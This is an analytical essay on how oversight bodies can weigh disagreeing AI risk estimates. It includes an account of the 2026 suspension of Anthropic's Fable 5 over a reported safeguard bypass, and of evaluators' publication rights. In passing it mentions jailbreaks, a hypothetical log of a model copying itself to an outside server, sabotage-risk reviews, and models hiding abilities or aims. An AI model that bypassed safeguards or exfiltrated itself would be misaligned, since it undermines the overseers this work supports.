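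A lab that wants its model judged safe could also manipulate this method by predicting that few others will answer "safe", which would make that answer look surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding accurate predictions to discourage this, but a small reward won't deter a company that wants to release a product.

This method could work better inside an organisation. An official could survey 50 of a lab's technical staff anonymously, asking whether the model had crossed a threshold and what share of their colleagues would say it had. If 30% said yes but staff had expected only 10% to, the official would have good reason to find out what the minority knows. The staff would share many blind spots, so the result should not settle the matter by itself.

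### When not to combine estimates

Averaging is meaningless if the parties answered different questions, for example if the lab's 1% covers one year and the evaluator's 20% covers ten.

Decisive evidence is another reason not to average. Suppose the evaluator's 20% rests almost entirely on a log that seems to show a model copying itself to an outside server. If the lab can prove that the server was part of an authorised test, the official should discard the 20% and ask the evaluator for a new estimate. If the log is genuine and the lab hadn't seen it, the official should discard the lab's 1% instead. Sometimes the evidence is decisive only when the parties combine it, as with the lab and evaluator who each gave a 50% chance that a safety test counted, and any average of their estimates would still be 50%.

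A single average can also hide disagreement about how the world works. Suppose the lab's 1%, the regulator's 5% and the evaluator's 20% are estimates of the chance of an accident per model release, and one of them is correct. Over ten releases, the chance of at least one accident is then 10%, 40% or 89%, and these average 46%. An official who first averaged the three estimates to 8.7% and then applied that figure to all ten releases would get 60%.

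Keeping only the average would also make it harder to learn from later releases. After five releases without an accident, the evaluator's view would look much less plausible, and the estimate for the next release should fall from 8.7% to 5.5%. Someone who had recorded only "8.7% per release" could not calculate this. An oversight body should therefore keep the separate estimates and the reasons for them, even if it also needs a combined one.

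### Whether such probabilities should guide policy at all

No pooling rule can help if the estimates being pooled are worthless. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have this problem. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI extinction risk.

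Forecasters can base a probability on past cases, a theory or personal judgment. Car insurers use past cases, but nothing like extinction from AI has ever happened. Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but AI risk depends on technology and politics, which nobody can model that way. Forecasts of extinction from AI therefore rest on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster differed by at least a factor of 100.

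Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can identify the better forecasters. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one would get the better Brier score. Pooling forecasts doesn't solve this, because forecasters may share a bias. Narayanan and Kapoor think the bias is probably upward, since people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it or to forecast it. They add that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, which a guess can't provide.

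The argument about track records is weaker than it looks, because the figure of a trillion events assumes that the two forecasters forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, and each event had a true probability below 1%, around a thousand would be enough. That is still far too many for AI catastrophes, but an oversight body might eventually collect that many forecasts of smaller incidents.

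Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss what would help if the risk were "negligible". Hickman also cites Metaculus forecasts of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which put the probability at 34% in mid-December and 70% by 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, when some commentators still said it would not happen. This is a good argument for numbers in general but a weaker one for extinction estimates, because forecasters can learn from many past wars but have no comparable record for human extinction.

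A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. The essay says that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but that forecast has no track record either. It recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why those policies should not also have to help if the risk is high.

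Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are persuasive when applied to estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100. A pooled figure of 3.7% would look like a measurement, but nobody can show that it is closer to the truth than 0.4% or 15%. Their objections are weaker against an estimate of the chance that a particular model will cause a serious accident within a year, because assessors have test results, incident logs and the records of earlier models. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can show skill.

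The chance of a disaster depends on what people do to prevent it, and forecasters seldom say what they have assumed about that. A low estimate might mean that the forecaster thinks the danger is small, or that they expect a government to step in. An official can avoid this confusion by asking each party for two probabilities, one with a proposed safeguard and one without it. Suppose the lab says 0.9% with the safeguard and 1% without it, and the evaluator says 5% and 20%. They disagree widely about how much the safeguard would lower the risk, with the lab expecting a drop of 0.1 percentage points and the evaluator a drop of 15.

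## Deciding while the parties still disagree

An official may follow every step so far and still find that the lab puts the risk at 1%, the regulator at 5% and the evaluator at 20%. The model is ready, and someone has to choose between releasing it and waiting. Whether the remaining disagreement matters depends on how high the risk must be for waiting to be the better choice.

### Where the decision changes

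Suppose that waiting costs 1 unit in delayed benefits and prevents an accident that would cost 50. Waiting is then the better choice when:

probability of accident > cost of waiting / loss that waiting prevents

The break-even probability here is 1/50, or 2%. At the lab's estimate of 1%, a release has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the waiting cost of 1. The expected loss is 2.5 at the regulator's 5% and 10 at the evaluator's 20%, so both of those estimates favor waiting.

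The regulator's and evaluator's estimates differ by a factor of four, but both are above the 2% threshold, so they lead to the same decision. The lab's estimate is below the threshold, so its disagreement with the regulator does matter. If the lab had said 3%, the official could wait without finding out who was right.

People can also use the line to agree on what to do without first settling how to combine the estimates. The plain average of the three estimates is 8.7% and the log-odds average is 4.9%. None of the unequal weights in the previous section brought either below 2.2%, which is still high enough to justify waiting.

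Sometimes the parties agree about the risk but disagree about how high it must be to justify waiting. That threshold rises to 4% if waiting would prevent only half of the loss. It rises to 20% if waiting would prevent only a tenth of the loss, for example because attackers could do nearly the same damage with other models already on the market. An official should ask each party what threshold it would use, as well as how large it thinks the risk is.

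### What another test is worth

A further test is worth paying for only if one of its possible results would change the decision. Suppose the official thinks the three estimates are equally likely to be right, and a perfect test would show which one is. Without the test, the official waits, at a loss of 1. With the test, there is a one-in-three chance of learning that the lab is right. The official would then release the model at an expected loss of 0.5, saving 0.5. Otherwise the official would still wait. The test is therefore worth 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17 units. If it costs more than that, the official should wait without testing.

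Tests are most valuable when the average estimate is close to the decision threshold. If the official is 90% sure that the lab is right and splits the remaining 10% between the other two, the average estimate is 2.15%, and the same test is worth 0.45 units.

An imperfect test can be worth nothing because no result would change the decision. Suppose the official again trusts the three parties equally, and a test gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if the lab is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. A reassuring result would lower the estimate only from 8.7% to 4.5%, so the official would wait whatever the test showed. For the test to change the decision, its rate of false reassurance would have to fall from 20% to less than about 4%. An oversight body can do this calculation before commissioning a test, and might avoid paying for an expensive one that would not affect its decision.

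### Adding a safeguard instead of waiting

Officials often have more options than release and delay. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than for any earlier model. The company had been able to rule out that previous models had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It decided that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. It tightened security against theft of the model, added filters for a narrow set of weapons questions, and kept the option of relaxing these measures if later tests showed the model was below the threshold.

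A cheap safeguard can make a disagreement irrelevant. Suppose one costs 0.1 units and prevents 80% of accidents:

| Estimate | Expected cost of release | Release with safeguard | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, 1% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Regulator, 5% | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Evaluator, 20% | 10 | 2.1 | 1 |

The lab and the regulator disagreed about whether to release the model, but both now prefer releasing it with the safeguard. Only the evaluator would still wait. At the plain average of 8.7%, the expected loss from releasing with the safeguard is 0.97, almost the same as from waiting, so an official might reasonably do either. All of this assumes that the parties agree about how well the safeguard works, which they may not.

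"We cannot rule it out" is a good trigger for measures like Anthropic's, because those were fairly cheap and reversible, but it would be a poor trigger for withdrawing a product. As models improve, their makers will be able to rule out fewer and fewer risks, so a policy that requires expensive action whenever someone is unsure would soon apply to every new model.

### Three rules and where they fail

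When no easy safeguard is available, an official needs a rule for acting despite the disagreement. Acting on the pooled estimate gives the smallest average loss over many decisions if the estimates are roughly right, but it fails when the parties share an error. Averaging also counts good outcomes as offsetting bad ones, but no number of successful releases would make up for a catastrophe that ended everything.

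A more cautious official could act on the most pessimistic credible estimate, so that a confident lab's low estimate can't offset a warning. But whoever decides which estimates are credible effectively makes the decision, and an evaluator that wants a delay has a reason to exaggerate. The rule also becomes stricter as more assessors join, even if the models are no more dangerous. Delay can be dangerous too. If a model helps defenders repair software before criminals attack it, someone can credibly estimate that withholding it would do serious harm. The rule therefore favors delay unless the official also considers the worst case for waiting.

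The third rule is to place the burden of proof on the developer, who may release a model only after showing that the risk is below the line. The developer has the best access to the evidence, but it is hard to settle what counts as proof. A lab needs about 150 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that something goes wrong in fewer than 2% of uses, and about 3,000 to show the same for 0.1%. Nobody can run such trials for a catastrophe, so the lab will have to argue that the risk is low, and it may choose tests that make the risk look low.

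Officials can also set a standard no developer can meet, such as proof that nobody can get past its safeguards. Computer Weekly reports that UK AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, so a developer held to that standard could never release anything. The institute's testers once needed minutes to find a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that defeats all of a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for later models. A more practical rule could therefore require safeguards to withstand a minimum number of hours of expert effort, and regulators could raise that minimum as safeguards improve.

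### When any party can act alone, or any party can object

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when several well-meaning people can each take the same step alone. In one of its examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

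Nobody in that story needs to be reckless. If each of five scientists has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them does. The most optimistic member of the group decides for everyone, and is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. They recommend that people in this position move toward the group's judgment, for example by voting or by considering what it implies that nobody else has acted.

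When several labs can each release a dangerous capability, the most optimistic lab decides whether it is released, and the errors are mostly harmful releases. Giving every party a veto reverses the problem, because the most pessimistic party then decides and the errors are mostly needless delays.

The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that 5% of models would cause a loss of 50 if released, that the rest would cause none, and that blocking a model causes a loss of 1. It also assumes that each party, like the selective evaluator in earlier examples, objects to 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and that the parties' errors are independent.

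| Rule | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models released | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can block | 0% | 100% | 2.50 |
| One party has a veto | 10% | 40% | 1.13 |
| Two parties each have a veto | 19% | 16% | 0.62 |
| Four parties each have a veto | 34% | 2.6% | 0.44 |
| Ten parties each have a veto | 65% | 0.01% | 0.67 |
| Five parties, two objections needed | 8% | 9% | 0.34 |

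When an accident is 50 times as bad as a delay, a few vetoes are worth having even though they block a third of safe models. Each veto after the fourth does more harm than good. If an accident were only five times as bad, one veto would be slightly better than none, and a second would make things worse.

In this example, requiring two objections out of five is better than giving any number of parties a separate veto, because two independent parties seldom both raise a false alarm. In practice their errors will often overlap, so an official should check that the second objection rests on different evidence from the first.

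A veto is easier to justify if it expires. An objection that holds a model back for two weeks while testers investigate is far less disruptive than one that lasts until the objector changes its mind.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

In June 2026 the US government blocked a model while its maker, Anthropic, insisted that the danger was minor. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted partners who used it to defend their own systems.

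Nobody doubted that the underlying model needed safeguards. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) quotes Anthropic's earlier warning that without safeguards Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage".

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also said that the government had explicitly approved the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made the weaker claim that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

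Officials already distrusted Anthropic. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) attribute this distrust partly to a dispute over military use of the company's models, and partly to the discovery that a South Korean telecommunications firm, which officials suspected of ties to China, had received access to Mythos. They also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

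On 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so the report went against its own interest, which made the report more credible. But Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model. At least five other companies called officials that night and the next morning.

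Anthropic says the government told it at 1 p.m. on 12 June to take both models down within 90 minutes. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m., requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the letter would have this effect, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

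### What each side said about the danger

Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor flaws, all already known, that other public models could find without any bypass. It called the technique narrow and argued that a standard strict enough to require recalling Fable 5 would stop every lab from releasing new models.

Officials described a much worse problem, maintaining that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick's letter cited a different reason, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.

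The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic was judging what this one technique had produced, while the letter was about what a foreign military could do with the whole model. The inclusion of Mythos 5 supports that reading. Mythos 5 was deliberately released with fewer safeguards, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards reveals almost nothing new about Mythos 5. But restricting both models makes sense if the concern is who has access.

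One disagreement, though, was over the factual question of whether the technique gave users abilities they could not get from other public models. The decision depended mainly on the answer, because if other models could do the same things, withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent very little harm.

The best-known accusation, the senior official's charge of "recklessness", was about how Anthropic had responded to the warning rather than how severe the problem was. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had said publicly that Amodei called the problem not serious and refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal and said that officials had given no details in their first call. Even if Sacks was right, a company can dismiss a minor problem as easily as a major one, so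 its response is weak evidence about the model. It is better evidence about whether the company would fix the next problem quickly, which officials may have cared about more.

### What outsiders could check

Just Security noted that the government had not released the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. According to the Harvard Law Review, Bloomberg obtained Lutnick's letter and published it on 16 June. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the concern. Amazon would not discuss what it had told officials.

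Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research, and that the model had only done what defenders need it to do. Hers is the most useful outside opinion from the first days because she is a specialist who had read the report, but Anthropic chose her to read it.

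More than 100 security experts then signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and listed other models with similar abilities, including a Chinese one that anyone can download. SC Media also reported that Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat, and that Zack Korman, who co-founded a security startup, thought the letter's claims contradicted each other. Most of the signatories had probably not seen Amazon's report, but their claim about other models still had some value as evidence because anyone with access to those models could test it.

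No outside testing organisation seems to have published its own test of the bypass. The public has only two second-hand accounts of what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, concluded. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first round of changes not good enough. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be stronger than any competitor's and still fall short of what a government wants, but an oversight body would need CAISI's own report to find out.

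It is also unclear what the government knew when it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis itself, Kessler pointed to CAISI. The official who spoke to Axios said the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. The 90-minute demand came less than a day after Jassy's call, so any tests of the bypass before the demand must have been quick.

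### How the dispute ended

Anthropic's engineers went to Washington, and the two sides spent more than two weeks on technical talks. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) says there were over 100 of them. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

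*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government when it found people misusing its models, to search for security problems and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models. It also promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests than before, including some ordinary coding work.

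Anthropic also published the results of trying the reported tasks on other models. Several less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including one of its small, cheap ones. This is good evidence that the particular technique added little to what attackers already had. A cautious official would next worry about better techniques, and the comparison does not show that those would also have added little.

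The reversal is poor evidence about who was right. The government would have lifted the controls if the danger had been serious and Anthropic had fixed it. It would also have lifted them if the danger had been trivial, because it would have wanted to back down and could have cited a new filter and some promises as the reason. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

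### Which steps were possible in June

An official on 12 June had only hours to decide. The table gives a judgment of how much of the procedure in the preceding sections the official could have followed that day, and how much by the end of the month.

| Step | On 12 June | By 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Check that both sides mean the same thing | Yes, in one call | Yes |
| Repeat the result and try it on other models | A quick version | Yes |
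| Share the evidence privately | Amazon's report, yes; secret intelligence, perhaps not | Mostly |
| Allow for incentives | Partly: officials knew who had called them, the public knew only of Amazon | Partly |
| Check track records | No, because neither side had a scored record | No |
| Combine probabilities | Only if someone had asked for them | Yes |
| Compare the risk with the cost of waiting | Roughly | Yes |

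The easiest step, and probably the most helpful, would have been for officials to tell Anthropic whether they feared this technique, broader ones or foreign access. The company could then have addressed their concern. By its own account, it was still working that evening from verbal evidence of one narrow bypass.

The most valuable test was to run the reported tasks on a few other public models. It would have shown whether Fable 5 helped attackers more than those models did, and either answer could have changed the decision. Anthropic said it had already run a version of this test by the evening of 12 June. Officials had good reason not to rely on the company's word, but CAISI could have repeated the test over a weekend.

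A short restriction was defensible given how little time officials had. A company with a large stake in Anthropic had warned them about a model that its own maker called dangerous without safeguards, and a few days offline would have done little harm compared with a serious attack. That argument weakens with each day without new evidence of danger, and Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks.

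A narrower measure might have been much less disruptive. Anthropic could have temporarily sent more cybersecurity requests to an older model, which is roughly what its new filter did in July. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. If both sources were sincere, a compromise was available on the first day, and the two sides failed to reach it during a few hours of bad phone calls.

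They also had no agreed measure of severity. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A shared scale would let the parties to the next dispute compare scores. A government that relies on it should still test the bypasses and assign its own scores, because the companies writing the scale have products to protect.

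## Keeping disagreement visible and honest

An oversight body can learn from a disagreement only if parties that disagree can say so and other parties gain little by pretending to disagree. The selective evaluator from earlier examples shows what happens when either condition fails. It objects to 60% of high-risk models and 10% of low-risk ones, and 5% of models are high-risk.

If a lab can secretly block half of this evaluator's objections, silence becomes less reassuring. A model that draws no public objection then has a 3.7% chance of being high-risk, up from 2.3% without the blocking. A published objection still raises the chance to 24%.

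Faking objections has the opposite effect to suppressing them. Suppose nobody blocks objections, but the evaluator gains from controversy and objects to 30% of the models it would otherwise have cleared. An objection then raises the chance of high risk to only 9.3%, while silence is as reassuring as before. Officials should therefore distrust silence if they suspect suppression, and objections if they suspect faking.

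Institutions outside AI have worked on both problems for decades, and four of their procedures are worth knowing in some detail.

### The EU's rule on diverging opinions

Article 30 of the EU's 2002 general food law requires EFSA to look out for conflicts between its scientific opinions and those of other bodies. When it finds one, EFSA contacts the other body, and the two make sure that each has seen the other's evidence. If they still disagree on a matter of substance and the other body is an EU agency, a scientific committee of the European Commission or a national authority, they must work together either to resolve the disagreement or to publish a joint document that explains what is contentious and where the data are uncertain.

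In 2023 the rule was applied to a difficult dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in food packaging. EFSA lowered its safe daily intake to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight, 20,000 times less than its previous limit. Germany's risk assessment institute proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's new one, and the European Medicines Agency also objected to EFSA's method. According to the joint documents, much of the disagreement was over whether changes in the immune cells of mice were a sound basis for a limit in people.

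Nobody changed sides, and the scientific dispute was still open when the Commission banned the chemical from most food packaging at the end of 2024. But anyone who read the documents could see what the experts were arguing about, which most readers could not have learned from two conflicting press releases.

The duty did not cover IARC, which is not an EU body, so IARC did not have to write a joint document with EFSA about glyphosate. An AI version would have the same gap if it covered a government institute and a regulator but left out the lab.

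### Dissent inside the US nuclear regulator

Article 30 deals with disagreements between organisations, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure for employees who disagree with the agency itself. The employee first raises the matter informally and can then file a *differing professional opinion* in writing. A three-person panel, with one member picked from names the employee suggests, reviews it. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. The agency publishes a summary of the outcome, and the employee can ask it to release the full file without sensitive material.

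The employee doesn't need a manager's permission to start this process, and management cannot choose the whole panel. Those are its best features.

The NRC's process for filing differing views has had mixed results. In the early 1990s an NRC engineer, Joram Hopenfeld, questioned the rules for repairing cracked tubes in steam generators. An outside advisory committee reviewed his case and reported in 2001. It found that several of his concerns deserved more work, though it did not recommend scrapping the rules. A dissent about an AI model that took as long to resolve would be useless, because the lab would have replaced the model many times by then. Some NRC staff have also said that filing a differing view damaged their careers, so staff probably disagree more often than they file.

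AI evaluators could easily copy the procedure. For example, METR's team was not unanimous about its November estimate of Anthropic's pace, but readers cannot tell how many people disagreed or whether they thought the figure was too high or too low. The dissenters could have explained this in a page of their own, subject to the same redactions as the rest of the report.

### Dissents in intelligence estimates

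A US National Intelligence Estimate gives the joint view of the country's intelligence agencies on a subject. An agency that disagrees can include its own view under its own name, traditionally in a footnote. The government doesn't have to publish the estimate or the dissent.

The best-known example is the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. Most agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence inadequate and doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department, who knew most about enrichment, shared its doubts about the tubes.

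The public paper published the same month left out the bureau's broader dissent and reduced the argument over the tubes to a remark that some specialists disagreed. In 2004 the Senate intelligence committee concluded that removing such caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. The procedure had worked for the few people who read the classified text but failed when somebody wrote a shorter version. An oversight body should therefore insist that any summary of a risk assessment include the main dissent.

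The State Department's bureau was right about the nuclear programme, but it did not dissent from the estimate's claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles of either. Even a good procedure for dissent cannot reveal an error that nobody disputes. Outsiders also cannot work out how often dissenting agencies are right, because most estimates stay secret.

### Looking for views that nobody present holds

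Earthquake engineers have a procedure that deals with part of that problem. In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States and disagreed widely about some sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) investigated and concluded in 1997 that much of the difference came from how the studies had collected and combined expert opinion. In one study, a single expert's view of ground shaking strongly affected the average.

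SSHAC's process separates two jobs that experts usually do at once. *Proponents* argue for a particular theory at a workshop, where others can question them. *Evaluators* (not AI evaluators) must set aside their own preferences and judge how well the data support each theory. They then build a model that gives every defensible theory some weight. An independent panel watches from the start and comments on whether the evaluators have left anything out.

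A SSHAC-style assessment aims to capture "the center, the body, and the range" of technically defensible interpretations. Averaging the views of the people in the room would not achieve this, because the evaluators must include a defensible theory even if nobody present believes it. If a lab and an outside tester both assumed that a model could not hide its abilities, the evaluators would still have to ask whether someone could defend the opposite view, and how much weight that view deserved.

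A plant's owner or its regulator usually starts the process and pays for it. The final report sets out the theories, the weights, the reasons for them and the panel's verdict. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC told US nuclear plants to reassess their earthquake hazards, and plants in the western states used one of the more demanding versions of the process.

Including every defensible view can produce an inconveniently wide range. Swiss plant operators went through the most demanding version of the SSHAC process in the early 2000s, and were so unhappy with the high and uncertain results that they paid for years of further work. Nobody can tell whether SSHAC studies are well calibrated, because the earthquakes that matter most may come once in 10,000 years. The process is also slow and expensive, so an oversight body might reserve it for a question that will recur with every new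 model, such as whether tests can detect hidden aims.

### What AI evaluators may publish

No law like Article 30 applies to AI evaluators. What they can publish depends on their contracts with the labs, and the terms changed a lot during 2026.

Anthropic used to hold a general veto over METR's reviews of its risk reports. The veto doesn't seem to have changed METR's conclusions, but it did keep some of the evidence from being published. For example, METR could not publish Anthropic's responses to its assurance checklist in its 2025 review. Companies had similar power over METR's report on four labs in early 2026, because they approved which non-public facts it could include. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process, which let them drop out quietly.

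Anthropic gave up that veto for METR's embedded team in October 2026, but it can still require redactions within categories set in advance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. The scope of the redactions therefore depends partly on how the company interprets the categories.

METR's two November reports on Anthropic came out under broader terms, which let the company redact "any non-public information". The terms may have been broader because METR began work on the reports in August, before the October announcement.

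OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication.

| Agreement | What the lab can keep out | What the evaluator can disclose about it |
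|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic | Anything, under a general veto | Varied between reviews |
| METR's November reports on Anthropic | Any non-public information | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Material in categories set in advance, as Anthropic interprets them | That redactions occurred, and whether METR thinks them justified |
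| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

The right to disclose a redaction is valuable even when the redacted material stays secret. In the example at the start of this section, a lab secretly blocked half of an evaluator's objections. If the evaluator could announce each blocked objection, its silence would be as reassuring as if the lab had blocked nothing, and each announcement would be as alarming as the objection itself. Real redactions are harder to interpret because labs also remove trade secrets from favourable reports. An evaluator should therefore be able to disclose both that material is missing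 and whether its conclusions depended on that material.

Disclosure still leaves the public relying on the evaluator's judgment, as it did with METR's redacted November assessment. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of opaque judgments, and would rather companies published the evidence. Anthropic replies in effect that some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, and that evaluators exist to see what the public can't. Both have a point, but Cotra's argument suggests a useful default of requiring labs to justify each redaction separately.

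The most serious restriction described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. A lab's most capable model is often one it has not released, so the most important findings may be about a model that Transluce cannot discuss in public. As a partial remedy, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take complaints about access or redactions to that committee. An oversight body that relies on the public report should ask the committee whether the full findings would change the oversight body's conclusion.

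Evaluators also have difficulty publishing what employees tell them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can use information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep a worried engineer's account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined.

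Conversations between assessors and lab employees may be rare. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

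In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce states that its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He also notes that Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, which makes its work look more like a contractor's than an independent assessor's. An official should give little weight to an absence of published criticism from Goodfire.

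As written, Anthropic's terms are better for making disagreement public, mainly because METR's embedded team has wider access and faces narrower redactions. They are untested in the most important case, when an evaluator wants to publish that the risk is high and the lab strongly disagrees. Gyges points out that Anthropic can also withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to support their independence. A legal right of access would do more for evaluators' independence than further improvements to the contracts.

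### Objections that disappear in private

Much of the disagreement between a lab and an evaluator never reaches the public because the two settle it first. That can be good, since the evaluator may have misunderstood something. But a reader who sees only the final version cannot tell whether the lab answered an objection or the evaluator never raised it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows a good way to keep disagreement visible. It examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on harmful aims of its own, and grades each objection as minor, significant or critical. If Anthropic answered an objection in private, METR leaves it in the document and marks it as resolved. If Anthropic's answer only made the problem less serious, METR gives both the old grade and the new one.

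In one case, METR objected that Anthropic had given too little information about whether its training rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic then privately shared more results from an automated scan of its training tasks. It also told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

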